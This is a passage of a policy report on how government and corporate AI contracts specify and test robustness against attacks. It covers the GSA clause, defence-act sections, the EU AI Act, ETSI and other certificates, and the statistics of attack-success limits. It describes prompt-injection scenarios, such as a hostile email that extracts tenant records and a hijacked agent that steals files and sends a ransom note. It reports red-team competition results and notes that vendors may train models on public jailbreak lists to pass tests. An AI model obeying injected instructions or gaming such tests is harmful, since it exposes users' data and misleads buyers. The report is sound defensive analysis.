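The June draft also remained broad because its requirements had to be passed down the entire supply chain, including to companies with no direct relationship to the main contractor (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The Professional Services Council called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

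GSA received more than 75 comments before it issued the final clause, 552.239-7001, in a memo it updated on September 28. GSA used a class deviation, which changes an agency's purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. The deviation took effect on October 19 and lasts until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. Contracting officers could use the clause before October 19 and may add it to existing contracts.

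#### When the clause applies

The clause covers contracts in which the government buys a large language model, chatbot, agent or similar product and government data goes into or comes out of it. The model must be a material feature of the product. Document and productivity tools can qualify, so the clause covers some software that OMB's exemption for common commercial products might exclude. The clause does not normally apply when a contractor uses AI only inside its own business.

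Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). For example, if a vendor's standard terms forbid automated testing, the government's right to test should prevail.

#### The right to test

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final text, in which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". The assessments may cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The list does not mention robustness to attack, though "safety" and "other factors" are broad enough to include it.

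The government's automated tests could go beyond a fixed list of old attacks by using another AI model to write attacks and revise them after each failure. The government could also rerun the same tests after every update to see whether the new version does worse. Nothing requires it to do either, and the clause sets no minimum score for products.

In March 2026, GSA gained a source of expertise through an agreement on AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. In a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. The result shows that government testers can help buyers tell more secure products from less secure ones, at least when the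 gap is large. But the agreement does not by itself require any vendor to make its products more secure.

The clause requires less of the vendor's own testing than M-24-18 did. In the March draft, the only testing methods a contractor had to document on request were those for detecting departures from political neutrality. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause still requires this documentation. A vendor may therefore have to show how it tests for political bias but not how it tests for prompt injection.

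#### Notices to the government

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The duty also covers changes that increase bias or make the model's answers worse. This notice requirement is the part of the clause most directly relevant to robustness, because an update can undo a defence that worked when the agency bought the product.

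But the seven-day notice applies only when a change weakens the guardrails. If a researcher discovers a new jailbreak for a model that nobody has altered, the notice would not cover it, even though the guardrails were weaker than everyone thought. The duty may also reward contractors for not testing their updates. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the effect of a change, so a contractor that did not attack its new version would have found little to report. Requiring contractors to repeat the security tests after each update would deal with this second problem.

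The March draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. During that time, an agency could attack both versions and compare the results.

The other deadline, 72 hours, is for reporting a material violation of the clause. A prompt injection that exposed government data might well involve such a violation, since the clause is mainly about protecting that data, but a red team's discovery that such an attack is possible probably would not. The March draft applied the same deadline to any confirmed or suspected security incident, which more clearly covered attacks in progress.

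#### Who else must comply

The final clause narrows the flow-down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and also handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

The effect on robustness depends on where the model runs. If a contractor sends an agency's prompts to a model on the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the clause should apply to it. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees the data and has no obligations under the clause. The contractor can retrain that model itself, which makes this gap less serious. A hosted model that only its developer can change is still the harder case. The main contractor must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors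 and can use their attestations as evidence, but large developers may refuse to sign, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned.

#### What failure costs

The government may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which made it clearer how a vendor could get a suspension lifted. If an agency ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor loses the business and may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. These penalties are large enough to matter to many vendors, but the clause doesn't specify how many successful attacks should trigger them.

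The comments changed the clause, but most commenters focused on issues other than security against attack. GSA removed most of the wording on political neutrality and added a definition of data that reveals how the government uses AI. The definition closely resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the final version as a stronger foundation for protecting government data. Will also reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

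GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6, but it is unconfirmed whether it did so on that date. The deviation applies to new GSA contracts regardless, but adding the clause to the Schedule would extend it to many existing vendors at once. By early December, the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, which is too short a time to show whether vendors have changed their products.

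### Defence contracts

The OMB memos do not cover AI in national security systems, so many military purchases need separate rules. Congress ordered some in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

Section 1512 directs the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. Unlike the civilian rules, it names prompt injection and jailbreaks, the attacks that matter for large language models. It also lists tampering with models, data leaks, attacks through suppliers, model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in the file that stores a model). The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Congress gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to produce the policy and asked for a report on the department's AI security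 by August 31.

Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, and then to amend its contract rules or take similar action to make those companies comply. The framework can extend the department's existing cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. Congress asked for an update on this work by mid-June as well.

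It is unconfirmed whether the department met these deadlines. Whether it did matters more to a vendor than the wording of the statute, because neither section sets a test that a company must pass. Until the department puts requirements into its regulations or contracts, a company can sell it an AI system without having any obligations under section 1513.

Section 1512 explicitly covers hostile inputs, but it is addressed to the department. Section 1513 would bind contractors, but much of its list concerns how a company protects its own operations: insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, and theft of models or data. Although the list also includes data poisoning and adversarial tampering, a contractor could vet its employees, secure its model weights and monitor its networks, and still supply an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in white text in an email. The department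 can avoid this by including the attacks named in section 1512 in the contractor framework. If it only adds AI to an existing checklist of security controls (specified safeguards that an assessor can check), it will mostly improve the security of the companies rather than of the AI systems they supply.

Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security requirements against how much they would slow the development and use of AI. Some balancing is sensible, since a six-month evaluation would protect nobody if the developer replaces the model after three months. But delays are easier to see than the harm that security requirements prevent, so an official comparing the two may tend to choose the lighter requirement.

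Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the latest models to be available to the Defense Department within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Thirty days is enough time for automated attack tests, but probably not for a long independent evaluation followed by repairs and retesting, unless the developer gives the department access before release.

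### The rules compared

The table covers what each instrument requires by its own terms. An individual agency can ask for more in a particular contract.

| Instrument | Does it name adversarial attacks? | Who tests | Pass mark | What failure costs the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-18 (2024, rescinded April 2025) | Data poisoning; also required red-teaming results for general-use generative AI | The vendor or outside testers; the agency too where rights or safety were at stake | None | Whatever the contract provided; the agency had to stop using AI that affected rights or safety if it could not manage the risks |
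| M-25-22 (2025) | No | The agency before award where practicable; the agency or vendor afterwards | None, though agencies may set performance standards | Possible loss of the bid; later remedies depend on the contract |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 (October 2026) | Not in its right to test, which lists "safety" and "other factors" | The government, if it chooses | None | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, removal costs of up to 25% of the order |
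| Section 1512 (fiscal 2026 defence act) | Yes, including prompt injection and jailbreaks | Left to the department's policy | None in the statute | Nothing directly |
| Section 1513 (fiscal 2026 defence act) | Yes: data poisoning and adversarial tampering | Left to the department's framework | None in the statute | Nothing until the department adds requirements to its rules or contracts |

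## What other governments and private companies require

British and European documents on AI security mention deliberate attacks more often than the US civilian rules do, and several call for testing before release. Most are advisory. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, but its security requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Corporate buyers mostly ask suppliers for an audit report and a certificate, neither of which requires anyone to test a model by attacking it.

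### Britain's code and the European standard built on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Like technical standards, it uses "shall" for some provisions and "should" for others. But the code is voluntary, so even the "shall" provisions are not legally binding. Four-fifths of respondents to the government's consultation endorsed the plan, which committed them to little because compliance was optional.

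The government intended the code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Endorsement does not make the standard law, so it binds a vendor only if a contract or regulation requires it.

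Both documents require developers and operators to build AI systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". None of the US civilian rules goes this far. But neither document describes the attacker or limits how often an attack may succeed. A literal reading would exclude every LLM on sale, since no known defence stops all prompt injections, while a loose one would admit any product with some defence.

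The testing provisions are easier to check. Suppose the city with the housing assistant writes EN 304 223 into its contract. The vendor counts as a developer because it adapted an LLM into a product, and must test the assistant as part of a security assessment before release. The city counts as a system operator and must run its own tests before deployment, with the vendor's support. Both must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the vendor could not forward the LLM developer's results instead of running its own evaluations.

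Two other mandatory provisions would help with the boiler email. The first limits the assistant to the permissions it needs to do its job, which is a good reason not to give it access to every tenant's file. The second requires a developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve to tell the operator. Prompt injection is such a threat, and a city that knows about it can have a clerk approve the replies.

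Several of the most useful measures are only recommendations: developers "should" use independent security testers, share the findings with operators, and repeat the security tests after a major update. A vendor could therefore fairly claim to have met the mandatory provisions even if it tested its assistant itself, only once, kept most of the results private, and later gave the assistant new tools without repeating the tests. The link to purchasing is also weak, because an organisation that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence but is only advised to make sure the provider follows the standard.

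A buyer also needs a way to check a vendor's claim of compliance. In January 2026, the trade association techUK reported that the specification for assessing conformity was still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Later that month, ETSI (2026) published a method for continuous, automated assessment of AI systems, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

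### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds vendors whether or not a buyer asks for security. Its main provision on attacks, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The list does not name prompt injection, but the general duty fits the boiler email, in which an outsider exploits a vulnerability to alter the assistant's output.

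Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" in a paragraph on errors and faults, and covers attackers in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, explains that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both problems. If a buyer drafts a tender from the Act's wording and asks for evidence of "robustness under Article 15", a vendor could answer with tests on blurry photographs and no evidence about attacks.

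Article 15 sets no threshold and does not mention testing, but other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that a user can expect. Buyers of high-risk systems should therefore get more information than M-25-22 or the GSA clause guarantees US agencies. But the provider chooses the thresholds and, for most kinds of high-risk system, assesses its own compliance, so in practice this resembles an attestation with fines for failing to comply.

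Many products that attackers could exploit are not high-risk under the Act. An AI system that decides who is eligible for housing assistance is listed as high-risk, but an assistant that answers emails about boilers may well not be, even though it can read the same files.

The EU has also given vendors more time to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment this year postponed the rules to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions about public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has published for this purpose, are legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the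 Act. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, such as the one based on Common Criteria, can have a similar effect for the requirements it covers. The bodies writing the harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Following ETSI's EN 304 223 does not give vendors the presumption of compliance.

The standard that matters most for attack testing is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, supports the part of Article 15 that deals with attackers. Its chapter on testing has headings for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing, the events in a system's life that trigger a test, and acceptance criteria. A good purchase requirement would cover these subjects, and a public buyer could cite the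 finished standard instead of writing its own. The standard's value will depend largely on the acceptance criteria. If vendors may set their own, meeting the standard will show only that they ran tests, not that their products did well.

The Act also applies to the companies that develop the largest models, which are hard to reach through procurement rules. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The city's small vendor could never have negotiated such a term. However, this testing is meant to find and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons. A developer could meet the requirement without learning much about whether a hostile email can extract a tenant's case notes.

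### Model clauses and a standard for buyers

A European public buyer that does not want to wait until 2027 can put similar duties into a contract now. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers wording for them, and a lighter version covers other systems. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, which bind the vendor once both sides sign a contract that includes them. According to its own text, the document is a work in progress that does not reflect an official position of the Commission, and buyers use it at their own responsibility.

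Article 8 of the clauses covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It repeats the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level and leaves the parties to describe the supplier's measures in an annex. A city with a capable security team could use that annex to describe the attacker, require an independent red team and set a maximum attack success rate, but a city without one might leave it nearly empty. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells complains that the 2025 revision did little to this article beyond adding a cross-reference to the Act. The criticism is fair, because buyers who need model clauses often cannot write a technical annex themselves.

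Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses for government contracts that involve AI, and these too bind a seller only if an agency includes them. Its *AI technical standard* (2025) covers how agencies should design, test, deploy, monitor and retire AI systems. The standard is written for agencies, so a seller has to follow it only if the contract says so. Neither the clauses nor the standard sets a maximum attack success rate.

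IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, takes public buyers of AI through defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and its product, writing the contract and monitoring performance. Bidders have to explain how they govern their own AI work and provide evidence about the risks of their product, which the buyer then scores. Whether anyone tests the product by attacking it depends on whether the buyer identifies attack as a risk worth testing. A buyer who does could use the process to compare bidders' red-team reports on the same terms.

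Experience with earlier checklists suggests that many buyers would struggle to judge the answers. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (*AI Procurement Checklists*, 2024) studied a Canadian government directive and a World Economic Forum guide, and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard research group to look for ways a vendor could follow the text of the forum's guide while defeating its purpose. The group found them mostly by reading requirements narrowly. For example, a vendor could claim that its model was too complex to explain, and an official without AI training might not know that a simpler model would have worked as well.

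Zick and colleagues were mainly concerned with bias and transparency, but the same trick would work with security. A vendor asked for evidence of adversarial testing could submit a long list of public jailbreaks that its model refuses. The official would need to know that the list was old and contained no hostile documents, and that the vendor had probably trained its model on it. Zick and colleagues conclude that a checklist helps an expert remember things but cannot replace the expert.

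Some AI systems never go through the checklist. One city used cameras and AI to analyse parking in a central square in a historically over-policed neighbourhood, under a contract too small to trigger the full procurement process. Elsewhere, a welfare case management system wasn't reviewed because nobody had planned to buy AI, but it turned out to use AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims. In Brazil, government teams build most of their AI tools themselves, so purchasing rules don't apply to those tools. The housing assistant could avoid the full process, as the parking system did, if the city began with a cheap pilot.

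### How companies review a supplier

A large company usually reviews a new software supplier before signing a contract. Its security team first asks what data the product will handle and what it could damage, because a tool that drafts marketing slogans needs less scrutiny than one that reads customer emails. The supplier then fills in a questionnaire, sometimes with hundreds of questions about encryption, staff access, backups and incident response. Many buyers use shared forms so that suppliers can reuse their answers, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published one for AI in 2025. Local governments in the US have a similar form, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet.

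The reviewer checks the answers against documents such as an audit report, certificates and a summary of a recent penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the supplier's systems. If something is missing, the buyer can ask for a fix, limit the data the product receives, accept the risk or choose another supplier. The contract then sets out security duties, a deadline for reporting breaches, limits on liability and perhaps a right to audit. Many buyers repeat the review every year, though often only by asking for updated documents.

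A buyer's security review can reveal that a supplier lets former employees keep their passwords, but it can easily miss prompt injection. Reviewers wrote most of their questions for ordinary software, and a penetration test may cover the website and network but not the model. A buyer that wants to test the product by attacking it usually needs permission, because standard terms for LLM services commonly prohibit attempts to get around their safeguards. Large customers can negotiate permission, but small ones generally accept the standard terms and download whatever documents the supplier offers.

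### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

The audit report is usually a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and pays an independent accounting firm to give an opinion on them. The report must cover security, and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

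To test a control, the auditor might take a sample of software changes and check that somebody approved each one. This is useful evidence about how the company operates, but very little evidence about how a model reacts to a hostile email, since an approved change can be just as vulnerable as an unapproved one. The criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to evaluate its controls, but they don't require it, or any attack on a model. A supplier can make model red teaming one of its controls, and the auditor would then check that it took place. A buyer has to read the report to find out whether the supplier did this, because SOC 2 reports differ in which controls the auditor tested.

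ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. The organisation must assess AI risks and decide how to treat them, consider how its systems could affect people, and keep checking and improving its methods. An annex lists controls, including some for verifying and validating AI systems, and the organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. A certification body audits the organisation, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

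An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could ask why a company that sells email assistants had never considered prompt injection, whereas a SOC 2 auditor might have no reason to ask. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not require red teaming, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received the certificate. A buyer could reasonably infer that Anthropic has a process for managing AI risks, but would have to look elsewhere to find out how often attacks on its models succeed.

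### AIUC-1 and testing by attack

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, does require test attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews the vendor's controls once a year, and an outside tester must attack the agent at least every three months, using methods that include jailbreaks and prompt injection. Other required tests look for harmful answers, invented facts and misuse of the agent's tools.

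The tests cover the agent, not just the model inside it. A quarterly schedule suits products that change often, and it goes well beyond what EN 304 223 requires. The certificate could also help buyers who never asked for it. If a vendor seeks certification for the product it sells to everyone, any fix it makes to pass should reach all its customers.

The vendor pays for the audit and the tests, so Anderson's complaint about assessors who depend on the companies they assess applies here too. AIUC addresses this by pairing the certificate with insurance for losses that AI agents cause. An insurer that certifies weak products will pay more claims, which gives it a better incentive than TRUSTe had with its privacy seals. That incentive is weaker for a company that mainly earns fees for arranging policies than for one that pays claims with its own money. AIUC-1 also has no single published attack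 success rate that every agent must stay below, so a careful buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which sells office automation software, have announced AIUC-1 certificates. Both sell to large companies, whose security teams can delay a purchase for months, so a certificate may pay for itself by speeding up sales. Neither case shows how secure the product was before the vendor sought the certificate, so it is hard to tell whether AIUC-1 made weak agents more secure or attracted vendors whose agents already tested well.

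### How often corporate buyers ask

There seems to be no independent count of how often companies require attack tests from their AI suppliers. The closest figures cover security reviews in general. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The increase is probably real, but the 64% figure may be too high. The respondents were mostly executives with an interest in cybersecurity, and the Forum wrote the report with Accenture, which sells security services. A "process" can also mean a questionnaire with no follow-up.

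Ordinary businesses do much less. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, only 14% of businesses said they reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. That question covered all cybersecurity risks, so the share that asks suppliers to test an AI model by attacking it must be smaller. Companies that sell red teaming sometimes publish higher figures, but they tend to survey people who already work in AI security, and they profit when readers believe that everyone else is testing.

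Evidence from contracts is no better. IAPP's opinion article *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the EU clauses as "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts, but a lawyer can borrow Article 8 and still leave the security annex blank. Companies do seem willing to demand certificates that are cheap and familiar. By September 2026, more than 140 businesses had signed a British pledge to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). Cyber Essentials certifies basic protection against common cyberattacks and does not test how an AI model responds to a hostile prompt.

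## Whether robustness can be specified and tested in a contract

None of the rules and certificates described so far sets a maximum attack success rate, but a buyer can write one into a contract and test whether the system meets it. The measured rate applies only to the system, attacker and outcomes that the contract describes, and a new model version can make it obsolete within weeks. For some harms, a buyer can get a firmer guarantee by limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

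### What the contract has to fix

A clause such as "The assistant shall be robust to prompt injection" gives a tester nothing to measure. To write a testable clause, the city with the housing assistant has to start by specifying the exact system: the model and its version, the vendor's instructions to the model, the filters around it, and the files and tools it can access.

Both the safeguards and the setting can change the result of a robustness test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) describes two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical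 interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The city would have learned very little about an assistant that works through case files from a good result for a coding tool.

The clause also has to describe the attacker. The city's outsider with an email account should be able to read the assistant's replies, since a reply can reveal how close an attempt came. The contract should set the attacker's budget in hours, money or attempts, and specify whether testers may use software that writes attacks automatically. Without a budget, the vendor could stop testing after a few attempts, and the city could keep attacking until something worked.

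"Success" needs a definition that two people reading the same log would apply in the same way. For the city, it could be any message to an outsider that contains another tenant's records. A success rate averaged over many kinds of harm is less useful. In CAISI's 2025 report *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, attackers tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. A contract can instead set a separate limit for each serious outcome.

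Details of the definition can decide who passes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, counted a human attacker's attempt as successful only if the agent also finished the user's legitimate task, while its automated attacks had to complete only the malicious task. The stricter rule for human attackers would be wrong for the city, because a leak of case notes is just as bad when the boiler complaint goes unanswered. Vague definitions also cause disputes. SecurityWeek describes a disagreement over whether a researcher had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. If a contract had required only "no jailbreaks", lawyers would have had to settle the question.

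Finally, the contract should list the changes that require a new test, such as a new model version, a new tool or a rewritten set of instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the newer system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. A city that assumed the newer version was at least as robust as the old one could have been wrong.

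### A limit of 1%, worked through

Suppose the city demands an attack success rate below 1%, and its tester makes *n* attempts without a single success. If the true rate were 1%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99. If the attempts were independent, all *n* would fail with probability 0.99ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be no more than 5%, so that a system with a 1% rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time:

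0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the tester needs 299 attempts with no successes to support the claim at 95% confidence. In general, *n* straight failures rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so a hundred failures would rule out only rates above about 3%. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs 473 attempts in total to support the same claim.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a successful attack (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22). To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 0.035%. A sensible vendor would ask for a longer test that allows a few successful attacks. The test can also be too easy if the vendor may repeat it and submit only the best run. A system with a true rate of 1% would have roughly even odds of passing at least once in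 14 tries, so the contract should count every run.

Even a system that meets the limit may be easy to break into. If the true rate is 1% and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. If the city wanted to keep the attacker's overall chance below 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, and the tester would need nearly 30,000 attempts without a success to show it. Automated tools can make that many attempts, but a human red team would take far too long.

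### Why adaptive attackers break the arithmetic

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures. If the assistant ignores a crude instruction but partly follows a politer one, the attacker knows what to try next, and the chance of success rises. Once an attack works, it will probably keep working, including against other customers with the same product, until the vendor changes something. The 1% figure does not measure the success rate after a working attack has been found.

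The tester's own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 299 attempts consist of about 30 wordings for each of ten basic tricks, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The tester has then made only ten independent observations. If all ten tricks fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26), rather than those above 1%.

A more basic problem is that the 95% confidence applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled, and a real attacker can use others. More attempts cannot solve this. CAISI's experiments show how much results can differ between kinds of attack. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The agent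 ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

The strongest of the standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, to develop attacks for this model. They designed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured success on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the buyer's system. A contract test that used only the standard attacks would have understated the attack success rate about sevenfold.

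Repetition can also raise the success rate by less than the formula predicts. When CAISI tried each of the five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. This suggests that the same attack kept failing on some tasks however often the testers repeated it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in computer use, where VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer therefore cannot reliably infer the risk of 200 emails from the result for one, and should measure it directly.

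### How stable the published measurements are

Public competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute's backing. Participants competed for prize money by attacking 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by trying to get an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Despite this low average, nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

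A later Gray Swan competition focused on prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and broke every one at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 would have met the city's 1% limit, even though attackers had broken it.

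The spread also shows why a buyer needs comparable figures instead of a vendor's description of its progress. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". That may well have been true compared with older Gemini models, but a buyer could not use it to compare Gemini with its competitors.

CAISI also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, while the reverse was not true. Buyers can therefore probably make a test more demanding by using attacks that have beaten a robust model, rather than the same number that have beaten only less robust ones.

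Developers now publish their own measurements. The table's figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from accounts of other results in VentureBeat, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and a piece by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI's internal results give the share of attacks a model resisted, so the table converts them into attack success rates.

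| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection | Average per attempt | 2.87% | Cross |
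| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Within 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Within 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice, with rates of 0.21% in OpenAI's internal test and 8.5% in Gray Swan's. Repetition explains part of the gap, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about 3%. The tests also used different attacks. OpenAI's came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, while Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its competitions. Those competitions took place months before Astra's release, so even 8.5% may be lower than what people could achieve by studying Astra itself. If the contract required only a rate "below 1%", the vendor could accurately cite the internal test as evidence of compliance,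 while the city could accurately cite Gray Swan's as evidence of a breach.

Results for a developer's best model may not apply to the model inside the product. On OpenAI's tests, attacks succeeded nearly 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. Models can also rank differently on different tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety.

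Despite these differences, the figures show substantial progress. The attack success rate fell by about two-thirds from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks, and it fell by about four-fifths from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on Anthropic's coding test. Measurements can show improvement when the test stays the same, but they are much less reliable for predicting how often an attack will succeed in a particular buyer's office.

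### Training against the test

Many skeptics of pass marks argue that vendors will train their models on any fixed test until the score no longer means much. Buyers face a similar problem under Common Criteria, where a laboratory evaluates a product against a fixed security target, but AI tests can lose their value faster.

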